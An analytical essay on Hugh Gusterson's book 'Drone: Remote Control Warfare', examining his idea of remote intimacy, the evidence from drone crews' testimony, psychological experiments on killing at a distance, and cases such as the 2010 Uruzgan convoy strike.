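# Hugh Gusterson on drone operators, remote intimacy and killing at a distance

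## Gusterson's book and the work of a drone crew

Hugh Gusterson is an anthropologist who studies weapons and the people who make and use them. In his short book *Drone: Remote Control Warfare* (2016), he examines how the United States kills with remotely piloted aircraft, chiefly the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. The crews who fly these aircraft over countries such as Afghanistan and Iraq mostly sit in trailers in the United States. Gusterson thinks it is at best half true that such distance makes killing easy, as many critics of drones hold. Crews may watch a person on screen for hours or days before they kill him, and they can come to feel close to the people they watch from thousands of miles away. Gusterson calls this closeness remote intimacy.

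### From nuclear laboratories to drones

Gusterson has spent most of his career studying nuclear weapons. He did his first fieldwork at an American weapons laboratory, and in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) he explored how scientists and engineers come to feel called to weapons work. The Guggenheim Foundation's *Hugh Gusterson* describes the political culture of nuclear weapons scientists and their critics as the core of his research. He taught at four American universities before moving in 2020 to the University of British Columbia, where, according to UBC's *Hugh Gusterson*, he holds a joint post in anthropology and public policy.

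Gusterson came to drones by following American counterinsurgency. He told Drew Zackary in an interview for the American Ethnological Society that ambiguous things attract him, and drones were ambiguous in several ways. The military could not decide whether to call the machines aircraft, or whether to call the people who flew them pilots. When he asked whether drone operators had been in combat, he got very different answers.

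Gusterson set out an early version of his thinking in *An American suicide bomber?* (2010), a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The newspaper columnist Richard Cohen had written that there was no such thing as an American suicide bomber. Gusterson replied that the drone operator is the suicide bomber's mirror image. People usually picture combat as warriors risking their bodies against each other. The suicide bomber destroys his own body and the drone operator keeps his out of reach, so each denies the enemy the chance to kill him in return. Gusterson added that the laws of war barely address this, since lawyers ask whether the weapon and the target are legitimate, not how close the attacker is.

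That argument concerns risk, and Gusterson wrote nothing in 2010 about what the operator sees. The word "intimacy" appears in the column, but in a quotation from the psychoanalyst Jacqueline Rose about the last moments a suicide bomber shares with the victims. By 2016, Gusterson was applying the word to drone operators.

In between, Gusterson wrote a chapter for *The American Way of Bombing* (2014), a volume on the norms of air war edited by Matthew Evangelista and Henry Shue. The table of contents in Geographical Imaginations' *The American way of bombing* (2014) lists it as "Toward an Anthropology of Drones: Remaking Space, Time, and Valor in Combat". Gusterson writes in the acknowledgments to *Drone* that he first conceived the book as an elaboration of this chapter. Chapter 2 of the book covers the same themes, with one section on time and space and another on valor, and returns to the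 comparison with suicide bombers on pages 57 and 58. He wrote the book during a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the historian Joan Scott gave him the phrase "remote intimacy" over lunch.

Gusterson got the commission by chance. MIT Press had asked his wife, Allison Macfarlane, for a book on nuclear reactors. She was too busy, and she told the editor that her husband kept reading articles about drones. The publisher wanted a short, teachable book that would come out early enough to influence the debate. On page 7, Gusterson says he aims to reframe an argument that had become polarized, rather than make a case for or against drones. Four essays follow, on the battlefield and the crews' work, on remote intimacy, on civilian casualties, and on law and democracy. He told Zackary that he wanted readers who liked drones, or who had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, to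 keep reading, so he waited until late in the book to give his clearest judgment, that strikes outside official war zones are illegal.

*Drone* won the Roy C. Palmer Civil Liberties Prize in 2017. In 2019, Gusterson published an article in *Current Anthropology* on drone warfare in Waziristan, a region of Pakistan.

### What a crew does

A Predator takes off from an airfield near the area it will patrol, and a local pilot flies it at first. Gusterson explains that communication between an operator in the United States and an aircraft in the Middle East is delayed by two seconds, which could easily cause a crash during takeoff or landing (p. 30). Once the aircraft leaves the local team's line of sight, a crew in the United States takes over. Their commands travel by fiber-optic cable to Europe and then by satellite to the aircraft, and the video returns by the same route.

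On page 39 Gusterson gives the delay as four seconds, which covers the round trip. He told Alec Ash in *The best books on Drone Warfare* that the signal takes about two seconds in each direction. The crew therefore sees the scene about two seconds late, and its actions take effect about two seconds after that. Insurgents who realize a drone is overhead reportedly exploit the delay by moving around a lot.

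The crew works in a ground control station, a windowless trailer about eight feet wide and thirty feet long. Gusterson puts three people in it:

- The pilot steers with a joystick, sets the speed with a lever and fires the missiles.
- The sensor operator runs the camera and aims the laser that guides a missile to its target.
- An intelligence analyst helps the other two make sense of what they see.

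Matt Martin, an Air Force pilot whose memoir Gusterson quotes throughout, describes a station with nine screens. The pilot and the sensor operator each had four and shared the ninth. Martin's top screen showed a map of Baghdad with an icon for his aircraft. Below it was the camera picture, and below that were two displays of engine, fuel and other flight data. Half of the shared screen showed a map with the positions of American forces, and the other half held chat windows where the crew typed messages to people elsewhere in the military. Nobody in the trailer could hear the engine or feel the aircraft move. Bill "Sweet" Tart, another pilot Gusterson quotes, says that building a three-dimensional picture from all these sources is an immense mental task.

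Drone crews spend most of their working time watching. Gusterson quotes (p. 34) the journalist Matthew Power's profile of Brandon Bryant, a former crew member who worked twelve-hour shifts, often overnight, six days a week. Bryant scanned roads, circled compounds and tracked activity that looked suspicious, and usually nothing happened. He learned to read novels on duty, glancing up at his seven screens every minute or two. An anonymous operator whom Jevglevskaja and Galliott quote in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* watched the same house for a month, at least eleven hours every day.

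A strike interrupts this routine. The crew needs permission to fire, and commanders, lawyers and analysts at other bases may be watching the same video and join in the decision. When American troops are fighting below, permission can come from a joint terminal attack controller, a soldier on the ground who directs air attacks. Once he tells the crew they are "cleared hot", they may shoot. They still have to choose a missile and an angle of approach that will spare bystanders, sometimes using a program called Bugsplat, which estimates the damage. The pilot then calls "rifle" and pulls the trigger, and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target until the missile arrives.

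The missile takes fifteen to thirty seconds to reach its target. Gusterson reports that many operators remember the flight as far longer because they spend it hoping no child will walk into the picture. Crews call the impact "splash". A fighter pilot would now leave, but the drone stays overhead while the crew works out what they have destroyed, how many people they have killed and whether any were civilians. The count can be difficult because the bodies are often in pieces. Crews also look for surviving insurgents who have run, and they may fire a second missile at them. Gusterson told Ash that this duty to circle and assess can last for hours.

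### The Rocket Man strike

Martin's first kill, which Gusterson retells on pages 38 to 40, shows these steps in order. Martin was following an insurgent who had a mortar, and whom he nicknamed "rocket man", through traffic in Sadr City, a crowded district of Baghdad. The man eventually parked the old Ford he was driving in the courtyard of a house with neighbors close on either side.

The controller on the ground cleared Martin to fire, but Martin kept circling, hoping the Ford would return to an open road, until his fuel was running low. Then he studied the courtyard from every angle. He calculated that if the missile hit the car in the middle of the yard, the brick wall would absorb much of the blast and the adjacent houses would suffer little damage.

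Martin flew out to about twelve kilometers and turned back toward the house. At ten kilometers he ordered his sensor operator, Senior Airman Juan Abado, to switch on the laser. Martin writes that a twitch of Abado's hand at the last instant might have sent the missile into the house next door, which was full of people. At 8.9 kilometers Martin began a three-second countdown to fire at 8.7. He took a last look at the street in front of the house, saw that it was clear, and squeezed the trigger.

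Seconds before the missile hit, an elderly man tottered along the street in front of the wall. The infrared picture flashed, then returned to show the Ford burning. The missile had gone exactly where Martin had aimed it. He concluded, "The Rocket Man had it coming. The old man did not."

Gusterson treats the old man's death as settled, but Martin is less sure. On page 51 Gusterson writes that Martin accidentally killed two children and an old man, and he said much the same to Ash. In a later passage, which Gusterson quotes on page 75, Martin remembers "having maybe killed" the old man. The difference matters a little for the story and more for the claim that crews see everything, because Martin remained unsure even though the aircraft had a clear view, the crew had time, and he cared about the answer.

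The delay probably mattered too. Martin saw the old man two seconds late, and any correction would have taken two more seconds to reach the aircraft. He had checked the street with some care before he fired, but that could not rule out someone appearing while the missile was in flight.

### The evidence and its limits

Gusterson did not observe any of this himself. In *Drone*, a 2017 episode of the podcast AnthroPod, he said that the book contains no participant observation, unless one counts standing at the edge of a few protests. He thought fieldwork would have produced a richer book, but one that came out four years later and perhaps had less effect. His defense of his method is a reasonable case for writing the book, though it does not make the sources any better. He said that the Air Force and the CIA rarely let academic anthropologists in, so someone who studies powerful institutions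 has to patch together press articles, short interviews, official reports and whatever else is available.

The most important of them is Martin's *Predator* (2010), as Gusterson says on page 29. Martin wrote it with a professional author, Charles W. Sasser, and readers cannot tell which of them supplied details such as the sweat stinging the pilot's eyes. Gusterson told Ash that he knew of no other book by a drone operator, but T. Mark McCurley's *Hunter Killer* (2015), the memoir of a pilot who rose to command a Predator squadron, was already out. Jevglevskaja and Galliott list it and a third book-length account, by Brett Velicovich, a former special forces soldier.

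Much of the rest comes from press and broadcast interviews, especially those with Bryant. Gusterson also draws on transcripts of a crew's conversation during a botched attack in Afghanistan in 2010, which the *Los Angeles Times* had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. These are the book's best evidence for how a crew talks during a mission, because they record what the crew said at the time rather than what its members later remembered or explained to a reporter.

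Gusterson also uses fiction. On pages 49 to 51, he discusses George Brant's play *Grounded* and Andrew Niccol's film *Good Kill* alongside Martin's account of going home to his wife after a shift. Both works follow a drone pilot who gradually breaks down. They illustrate his point but are not evidence for it. Gusterson notes that Niccol based his hero loosely on Bryant. A reader who encounters Bryant in a magazine profile, an interview and a Hollywood film may overestimate the amount of evidence, because much of it comes from one man.

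Gusterson is also careless about what Bryant did. He calls Bryant a drone pilot on page 34, but on page 74 he quotes him describing himself as "the responsible one who guided the missile in", which is the sensor operator's job and the one Abado had in the Rocket Man strike. Jevglevskaja and Galliott identify Bryant as a former sensor operator. Gusterson habitually calls everyone in the trailer a "drone operator", which hides the difference between the two jobs. The pilot decides when to fire, while the sensor operator has to keep the crosshairs on a living person until the missile hits, so we can't assume that they remember a strike in the same way.

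A broader objection is that very few crew members have spoken in public. Security rules forbid them to discuss details of their work with outsiders, and colleagues have called some of those who did speak disloyal. Jevglevskaja and Galliott, writing almost two decades after the first armed Predator mission, could count the airmen who had told their stories on one hand. Alex Edney-Browne holds that the testimonies are rich enough to generalize from, but Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer, advises caution because they are so few and because writers keep citing the same ones in a circle. A serving Air Force drone pilot, who spoke to AnthroPod under a pseudonym, complained that outside experts tell the crews' story for them and "just don't get it right", but he also blamed the rules that stop crews from telling it themselves. Gusterson, however, told Zackary that two or three operators approached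 him after publication and seemed to like the book.

Chapa's caution seems right for some of Gusterson's claims and too strict for others. On page 80, Gusterson describes Bryant sobbing by the roadside and a colleague who drank a bottle of whiskey after every kill. He concedes that these cases "may not be typical of all drone operators", but adds that the reactions are real. A few well-attested cases are enough to refute the claim that killing on a screen never troubles the killer. To say how often it does, Gusterson would need a proper sample of crews, not just individuals like Martin and Bryant.

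## Remote intimacy and whether distance makes killing easier

The critics whom Gusterson opposes argue like this:

1. People find it easier to kill someone when they do not perceive him as a human being.
2. Distance keeps the killer from perceiving his victim as a human being.
3. Drone crews kill from a very great distance.
4. Drone crews therefore find it easy to kill.

Gusterson mainly rejects the claim that distance hides the humanity of the people being killed. He thinks this was true for bomber crews, but drone crews can see their targets through a camera. He also doubts that people always recoil from killing someone whose humanity they can see.

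### Grossman's graph and the PlayStation argument

The critics take much of their case from *On Killing* (1995) by Dave Grossman, a former lieutenant colonel in the US Army. Grossman holds that most people strongly resist killing at close range, because they can see that the enemy is young or old, scared or angry, and much like themselves. Gusterson describes a graph (p. 72) in which Grossman plots the ease of killing against physical distance as a straight line, from "sexual distance" to "bomber range". Bomber crews and the officers who launch nuclear missiles should therefore find it easiest to kill.

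Some bomber crews agreed that distance made killing easier. In *Drone geographies*, the geographer Derek Gregory quotes a veteran of Britain's Bomber Command who said that the lights below him "weren't people to me, just the target", and who put this down to "the distance and the blindness". Drone crews are also far from their targets, but Gregory points out that video lets them see them.

Other critics reply that the screen makes crews detached. In a 2010 report on what it called the "PlayStation mentality", the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian peace organization, argued that operators see "mere blips on a screen" instead of people. Philip Alston, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, warned of the same danger that year. These critics worry about both the distance and the equipment, since a crew with a joystick and a monitor appears to be playing a game.

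Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *Not so remote drone warfare*, answers that nobody has produced evidence of such a mentality, and that many other weapons put a screen between killer and victim. Commentators called the 1991 Gulf War "Nintendo warfare" long before armed drones existed. He adds that even an infantryman at close range may look through a night sight, which Grossman says turns the enemy into "an inhuman green blob". This last example helps the critics more than Jeangène Vilmer allows, because if a night sight can make a man a few yards away seem less than human, a drone's infrared camera might do the same, however sharp its picture.

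### What Gusterson means by remote intimacy

Gusterson introduces the term "remote intimacy" on page 47. He writes that drones put more distance than ever between killer and victim, but that video gives operators "a sense of experiential immersion in their victims' deaths". Having to stay and count the dead strengthens that sense. He says this intimacy "at least partially" offsets the impersonality of killing from so far away. In his view, drones make killing "both easier and harder".

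In chapter 3 he also uses the term for a feeling that develops before a strike. Crews who watch the same ground for weeks come to feel that they know the people who live there. One operator had learned that a certain man went outside to relieve himself at five every morning (p. 64). A crew can know how a man lives without seeing how he dies, or the reverse. Jeangène Vilmer's terms are more exact. He distinguishes between physical distance, perceptual distance, which depends on what the operator can see and hear, and epistemic distance, which depends on what the operator knows about the other person.

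On page 72 Gusterson compares the drone operator with a nuclear missile officer in a bunker in Montana. They are about equally far from the people they might kill, so Grossman's graph puts them in the same place. But the missile officer would never see his victims, while the drone operator sees them before and after he kills them. Gusterson is right that the graph leaves this out, but his comparison cannot show whether seeing the victims makes killing harder.

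Peter Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth and a former Royal Air Force chaplain, has much better evidence on this than Gusterson had. For *The Distance Paradox*, he observed the two British Reaper squadrons and conducted 90 interviews with crew members, former crew members and their partners between 2016 and 2018. Lee notes that in January 1918 the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. By the Second World War, bombers were attacking from as high as 25,000 feet, and by 2003 the RAF could launch a cruise missile from more than 500 kilometers away. Lee's distance paradox is that Reaper crews are on another continent, yet at full magnification they see people about as well as McCudden saw the aircraft in front of him.

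One Reaper pilot, who had flown fast jets, told Lee that a crew might watch a man for weeks as he played with his children and helped his wife around their compound. After the strike, the crew would keep watching as the family received the body. Lee also sat behind a sensor operator who guided a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half minute the missile was in the air, then said his heart was beating out of his chest. Lee has described himself as a cautious advocate of military drones, and the RAF gave him access, but he does not play down how much the work affects people.

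In *Distant Intimacy*, the political theorist John Williams uses nearly the same phrase as Gusterson to describe a moral relationship. He accepts that long surveillance gives operators detailed knowledge of their targets and may help them to spare civilians, but he objects that only the operator gains this knowledge. The target cannot see, answer or threaten the operator, and whether he counts as someone it is permissible to kill depends on how the operator's side has drawn the boundaries of the war. Williams's objection would apply even if the operator felt deeply for the target.

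Remote intimacy also differs from voyeurism, which Gusterson discusses on pages 62 to 64. He borrows a definition from the photography critic Liz Wells, who says the voyeur exercises power by turning another person's body into a spectacle for his own pleasure. Martin called himself "a voyeur in the sky", and soldiers have passed around videos of drone strikes, some set to pop music. Gusterson treats intimacy as a counterweight to such voyeurism, but the two can be hard to tell apart. He cites Brandon Bryant's memory of watching Afghan couples have sex on their rooftops as an example of voyeurism, while Jeangène Vilmer quotes the same remark to show how close crews come to their targets. Bryant saw the same thing on the screen in either case, so the difference has to lie in how he felt about the people he was watching, which we can't tell from his remark.

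Gusterson quotes Gregory on two differences between playing a video game and operating a drone (p. 71). A player can pause or restart, while a crew's video keeps running. Games also show stylized landscapes with only cartoonish enemies in them, whereas a crew has to work out who is an enemy. Being absorbed in the machine is also different from feeling close to people. Martin once thought about ejecting when his drone was about to hit another aircraft, which shows how thoroughly he had forgotten he was in a trailer, but not how he felt about anyone on the ground.

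### Belief in the target's guilt

Gusterson argues that some killings trouble operators and others please them, depending on whether the operator thinks the target deserved to die (p. 77).

Gusterson's best example is the death of two boys in Iraq, which he quotes from Martin's memoir on pages 75 and 76. Martin had just fired at a truck and a group of insurgents when the boys rode into the picture on one bicycle. The older looked about eleven, and the younger balanced on the handlebars. Martin remembered pedaling his little sister up a hill in Indiana on a similar bicycle, and he could smell her hair. He also thought of the old man he believed he might have killed in the Rocket Man strike, and wrote that this was like that day, "only ten times worse".

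Martin was not troubled in this way by the deaths of the insurgents, though he killed them from the same distance and on the same screen. Gusterson concludes that physical distance was not "the only or even the key variable" in how Martin felt. This is a fair conclusion about why Martin's reactions differed, since distance was the same in every case, but distance may still have affected all of them. To find out how distance affects such reactions, Gusterson would have to compare Martin's with those of people who killed similar targets at close range.

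Martin also meant to kill the insurgents but not the boys, so the cases differ in intent as well as guilt. He may have suffered because the boys were innocent, because he had lost control of what his missile did, or both. The old man's death allows the same two explanations. A cleaner test would be a strike in which the crew deliberately killed someone they believed guilty and still felt bad about it.

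Gusterson quotes such a case himself (p. 73). An operator had watched people for weeks, including Taliban fighters hiding weapons, before a superior ordered him to shoot. He felt remorse because he was taking fathers away from their children. "They were good daddies", he said. Gusterson's claim could be defended on the grounds that the children were innocent, so the remorse still followed a judgment about who deserved to suffer. But that would widen the claim considerably, since most insurgents have families. And the same thought did not stop Bill "Sweet" Tart, who told an interviewer that a strike would affect the target's family but that the man had "brought it on himself" (p. 78). In a longer version of these remarks that Gregory quotes, Tart says he would speak of "seriousness" and not of an emotional connection, which fits poorly with Gusterson's use of him as an example of intimacy.

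Lee's interviews contain clearer exceptions. Two operators had become unable to kill, even when they had positively identified an enemy fighter and had permission to fire. One of them, whom Lee calls Jake, once had to choose which of two men to hit, and he asked what right he had to decide which would live another sixty years. In *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (Brookman-Byrne, 2020), Lee says that Jake's first shot blew off a Taliban fighter's lower leg. At the other extreme, a very experienced crew member told Lee that he was "absolutely cold" during a strike and that his heart rate barely moved. Yet nobody told Lee that they regretted a particular strike. An operator can evidently believe that he was right to kill someone and still be unable to kill again, a possibility that Gusterson's contrast between jubilation and anguish leaves out.

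So belief in guilt matters, probably a great deal, but it does not determine how an operator will react. Martin's case is also a problem for the idea of remote intimacy. The boys and the old man were on his screen for seconds and he knew nothing about their lives, yet theirs were the deaths that stayed with him. In his case at least, something other than the long watching that Gusterson emphasizes made a death hard to bear.

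### Seeing pain without sympathy

Gusterson uses two writers to question whether a better camera would make killing harder by showing the crew more of the victim's suffering. One of them, Elaine Scarry, argues in *The Body in Pain* that nobody feels another person's pain directly, however close they stand. People infer it from signs such as cries and facial expressions. A drone crew cannot hear cries or see facial expressions, but it sees other signs. Bryant could watch a wounded man clutch his leg and then fade on the infrared screen as his body cooled.

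In *Regarding the Pain of Others*, Susan Sontag warns against assuming that such signs will move everyone who sees them. White Americans took their children to lynchings and kept souvenir photographs. Jeangène Vilmer adds the genocide in Rwanda, where the killers mainly used machetes, and the massacre at Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines shot 24 unarmed civilians at close range. These cases show that seeing a victim's face does not always prevent killing. But they include only people who went ahead, so proximity may still restrain others. The cases also count against reading Gusterson optimistically, as suggesting that crews who see more will kill more reluctantly.

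### Experiments with ladybugs

Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment on killing people, so the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues used ladybugs, which many people find cute. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes their 2017 study. They gave each of 317 students ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and told them to kill at least two with a machine that only appeared to grind them up. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room and watched and heard it over a video link. The students in the other room chose to kill more. Half of them believed the machine was on the far side of the country, but this made no significant difference.

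That last result fits Gusterson's argument, since moving the machine to another continent made little difference once it was out of the room. The other results fit less well, because students with a live picture and sound still killed more readily than students in the room with the machine.

Rutchick's group repeated the experiment with 205 students and got a somewhat different result, reported in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026). Beyond the required two, students near the machine killed 4.37 ladybugs on average and remote students killed 4.96, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The remote students felt less bad about it, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feelings, compared with 5.91 for those nearby. The 2017 experiment had found a clear difference in killing and none in feelings. In the new experiment, students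 who felt less bad also killed more, but they reported their feelings afterward, so the researchers could not tell which came first.

The remote students felt farther away, but they did not find the task significantly less vivid or real. Apparently a picture can seem real and still upset the viewer less than being in the room would, which is why Gusterson's "partially" is important.

Seeing the victim nonetheless makes some difference. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a word test wrong. They knew she was not real, but they were more stressed when they could see her than when she was hidden and they communicated only by text.

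These experiments don't fully test remote intimacy, because no participant spent weeks getting to know a victim. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying long surveillance in later work. They also warn against assuming that killing an insect in a laboratory involves the same psychology as killing a person in a war.

### French and Ukrainian crews

French crews, unlike the American ones in Gusterson's book, work from inside the theater of war. France has flown drones from Niamey in Niger since 2013 and began armed strikes in December 2019. Jeangène Vilmer, who then worked at a French military research institute, asked crews whether they thought they were fighting a remote war. All of them said no, because they had deployed.

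Their view of the target still comes from a camera, however. A crew member told him that when an image becomes too difficult, "we zoom out to protect ourselves". If the crew does not, the commanding officer is supposed to do it for them. They would hardly need to do this if the screen already protected them enough. The French case suggests that Gusterson's word "remote" covers two separate things, being far from the target and being far from the war. The closeness he describes requires only the first, while the second matters more for what happens when the crew goes home.

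Ukraine's first-person-view pilots are a harder case. They wear goggles that show the view from a small, cheap drone packed with explosives, and they fly it into the target. They work near the front and may see a man for only a few seconds before the picture cuts out. Three Ukrainian servicewomen told Ward that this was nothing like a video game (*In war you can't start over*). They had to decide in seconds while Russian forces hunted them.

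These pilots have little chance to learn how their targets live, but they can see their faces up close. Dmytro Havinskyi hunted Russian soldiers until 2023 with Mavics, small commercial drones. He told Terajima (2026), in *Never look at the face*, that he tried not to look at a soldier's face before the kill because "it could stick with you". Like the French crews, he was trying to avoid a closeness that he found dangerous to himself and that a glance could create.

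Other pilots react differently. In The Times' *Inside Ukraine's deadly drone war*, a co-pilot shouts "Yes, yes, yes!" as his pilot closes on a Russian who has stood up in his foxhole and grabbed his rifle. Nine leading pilots in Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) said they slept well and regarded their hits as necessary defense. But reporters met them at a competition, which pilots who had broken down were unlikely to attend.

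*Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, 2026) describes a more disturbing case, in which a Russian pilot had 15 seconds to look at a young civilian and struck anyway. Russian military channels celebrated the strike as the elimination of enemy forces until independent monitors realized who was in the footage. The pilot may have mistaken the civilian for a soldier or may not have cared, but either way the close view did not save the victim.

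*UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (2026), by the Ukrainian organization Veteran Hub, draws on interviews with 39 former drone operators, 32 of whom had flown strike missions. Working through a screen had not cut them off from the reality of the war, and one said that in flight he felt as if he had wings instead of legs. Most did not find it traumatic to strike the enemy, especially since they believed they were saving their comrades. This fits Gusterson's view that moral judgment shapes how operators react to killing. But some said that physical distance made strikes easier to process, and some protected themselves by treating combat as a game. The critics therefore described a real effect but were wrong to attribute it to all operators.

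### A closeness that runs one way

Intimacy is usually mutual, but a man watched through a drone's camera shares nothing willingly. Gusterson opens the book (pp. 3–6) with two accounts that show this. The first, from the *New Yorker*, describes the killing of Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, as officials at CIA headquarters watched. Mehsud, who had diabetes and a kidney ailment, was lying on the roof of his father-in-law's house on a hot night, receiving an intravenous drip. His wife and uncle were with him. The picture stayed steady as the missiles launched. The strike killed Mehsud and eleven others, including his wife.

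The second account comes from congressional testimony by the family of Momina Bibi, a 67-year-old Pakistani woman. She was in a field with her grandchildren the day before the Muslim holiday of Eid. Nine-year-old Nabila was gathering okra with her when she heard the drone. Then everything went dark and someone screamed. Nabila's thirteen-year-old brother, Zubair, remembered the ground shaking and a poisonous smell. A second missile followed several minutes later. The children's father said that Bibi had held the family together like the string of a pearl necklace.

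Gusterson presents the watchers' experience as silent and purely visual, while the Bibi family's involves every sense and continues long after the strike. He calls the view of Mehsud "simultaneously intimate and remote" on page 3, but on page 6 he describes the operators' perspective as "remote and objectifying", without explaining the change. The watchers saw a sick man and the woman caring for him in great detail, and they killed them both. But the two accounts cannot show how any crew felt, because the *New Yorker*'s source was an official who had watched the recording, and the Bibi family never learned what the crew had seen.

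Gregory thinks that crews save their real closeness for their own side. Crews often say that they are eighteen inches from the war, the distance from eye to screen. One officer used the phrase when talking about an American soldier he could hear calling for help on the radio. The crew and the soldier can talk to each other, whereas Afghans appear only as silent figures. Gregory argues that this bond with the soldiers makes crews more likely to read an Afghan's movements as hostile. He also quotes a female pilot who said that she did not want to be like the submissive, covered women she watched.

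This objection does not refute Gusterson's psychological claim, because an operator's feelings can be real even if the person he is watching knows nothing about them. But it limits what follows from the claim. The operator can zoom out, and he alone decides what sort of person he is looking at. If he has misjudged a farmer or a grandmother, feeling close to them will not correct his mistake, and they cannot correct it either.

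## How crews interpret video and who is responsible for a strike

A crew watching silent video must decide what sort of people it is seeing without being able to ask them anything. Gusterson uses the term "remote narrativization" for how operators turn fragments of what they see into a story about those people and a judgment of them (pp. 65–66).

Gusterson's examples follow a pattern, though he never sets it out step by step. The crew begins with a frame, such as the belief that the people below are insurgents, and reads unclear images to fit it. It fills the gaps with assumptions about how Afghans or Iraqis behave, and then decides what these people deserve. He argues on page 69 that if the frame is strong enough, the crew will discount evidence on its own screen.

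One of Gusterson's examples comes from Martin, who once watched an Iraqi with a broom and a broken shovel working on a side road near an unused mosque. Someone digging in a road might be planting a bomb, so Martin kept the camera on him. The man stretched, yawned and wiped his brow, and Martin decided that he was an ordinary citizen who hoped people would use the mosque again. Then an American convoy drove past and broke up the surface the man had just repaired. Martin saw his shoulders slump and took this for defeat, though it could as easily have been rage. On another occasion Martin guessed that a building was a law office, although he could not make out the sign and could not have read the Arabic anyway, and Gusterson asks how he could have known.

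Everyone who watches silent video interprets it, so the danger is that they stop revising their interpretation. Martin suspected the road-sweeper at first but dropped the suspicion after watching him for a while. A crew over Afghanistan in 2010 watched for hours and became more certain of its interpretation.

### The Uruzgan convoy

That crew was following three vehicles through Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010. This was the botched attack whose transcripts the *Los Angeles Times* had obtained. Gusterson takes his account from David Cloud, a reporter at that newspaper. *American High-Tech Weapons Fail to Prevent Tragedy* (Cloud, 2011) also draws on two Pentagon investigations and on interviews with officers and Afghans who were there.

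More than two dozen people had set out before dawn from three mountain villages. They included students, shopkeepers and families with small children, and they drove together so they could help each other if a vehicle broke down. Many were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had long treated harshly. A few miles away, an American special forces team was looking for insurgents, and intercepted radio traffic suggested that the team was about to be attacked. The Predator crew in Nevada therefore expected to see insurgents before it knew anything about the travelers.

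While it was still dark, one driver flashed his headlights at another. The pilot of an AC-130 gunship also overhead reported that the vehicles were "signaling". The Predator pilot asked his camera operator whether one man had a rifle. The operator said it might be a warm spot where the man had been sitting. Fifteen minutes later the operator thought it had been a rifle, and the pilot agreed. Gusterson adds that a rifle would have proved little, because Afghan civilians often carry them.

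The camera operator also noticed a cold spot on each passenger's chest. The pilot replied that Afghans had taken to wrapping things in their clothes so that crews could not identify them. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations, Gregory points out that this explanation made even the lack of visible weapons suspicious.

At 6:15 the convoy stopped and the passengers knelt on what looked like blankets. The camera operator said they were praying and took this as proof that they were Taliban: "I mean, seriously, that's what they do." The crew's intelligence coordinator predicted that they would do something "nefarious". But devout Muslims on any side of the war would pray at dawn. A special forces sergeant who later saw the video was not sure they had been praying and thought they might have been urinating.

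Gusterson writes that the crew saw the travelers kneel to pray when it first spotted them, but by his own timings the crew had by then been following them for more than an hour. The prayer confirmed what the crew already believed, which supports his theory better than his own account does.

The screeners, watching the same video at a base in Florida, were less sure. When one of them reported a child, the camera operator answered "Bullshit! Where?" and doubted that Afghans would have children out so early. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call out children but not rifles. At 7:38, according to Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011), the pilot told the ground team that the screeners now counted 21 men of military age, no women and "two possible children". The team, which could not see the convoy, asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The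 camera operator said adolescents or teens, and the pilot suggested early teens. A soldier on the ground replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. In the exchanges Gusterson quotes, nobody reports seeing a child with a weapon.

By then the vehicles were driving away from the American soldiers, which the Americans took for an attempt to outflank them. Helicopters attacked the convoy with missiles and rockets. The Predator crew was jubilant until it saw women and children in the wreckage. "No way to tell, man," said one member, and the camera operator agreed that they couldn't tell from where they were. If that was true, they couldn't have told earlier that morning either.

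Villagers said 23 people died. Gusterson gives the American figure as 15 or 16, but the military's own summary, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010), lists up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The sources also differ on how long the crew watched. Gusterson says four and a half hours, and *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) gives more than four. The military investigation put it at three and a half, according to *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

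More importantly, Gusterson writes only that "an attack was called in", so a reader could easily assume that the drone fired. The US Air Force (2010) stated that its drones used no weapons in this case, so the crew contributed to the deaths only through what it told other people.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military investigation, found the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He concluded that it had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed two command posts for failing to analyze the crew's reports for the ground commander. They then took twelve hours to report likely civilian casualties, which they should have reported at once. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report the casualties, although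 the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, reprimanded four senior officers, admonished two junior ones and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew.

### The people behind a strike

Strikes involve far more people than the crew in the trailer. Gusterson cites a *Foreign Policy* estimate that it takes 168 people to keep one Predator in the air (p. 30). About seventy of them maintain and arm the aircraft at airfields near the patrol area. The commanders, lawyers and analysts who may join in the decision to fire work on the battlefield, at a control center in Qatar and at bases in the United States. Not all 168 people share that decision, since a mechanic who attaches a missile helps make a strike possible but has no say in where the missile goes.

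The anthropologist M. C. Elish spent fourteen months with people who fly, plan and assess Air Force drone missions. In *24/7*, Elish (2018) prefers the term "drone operations" to "drone" because calling the machine unmanned hides the human labor it depends on.

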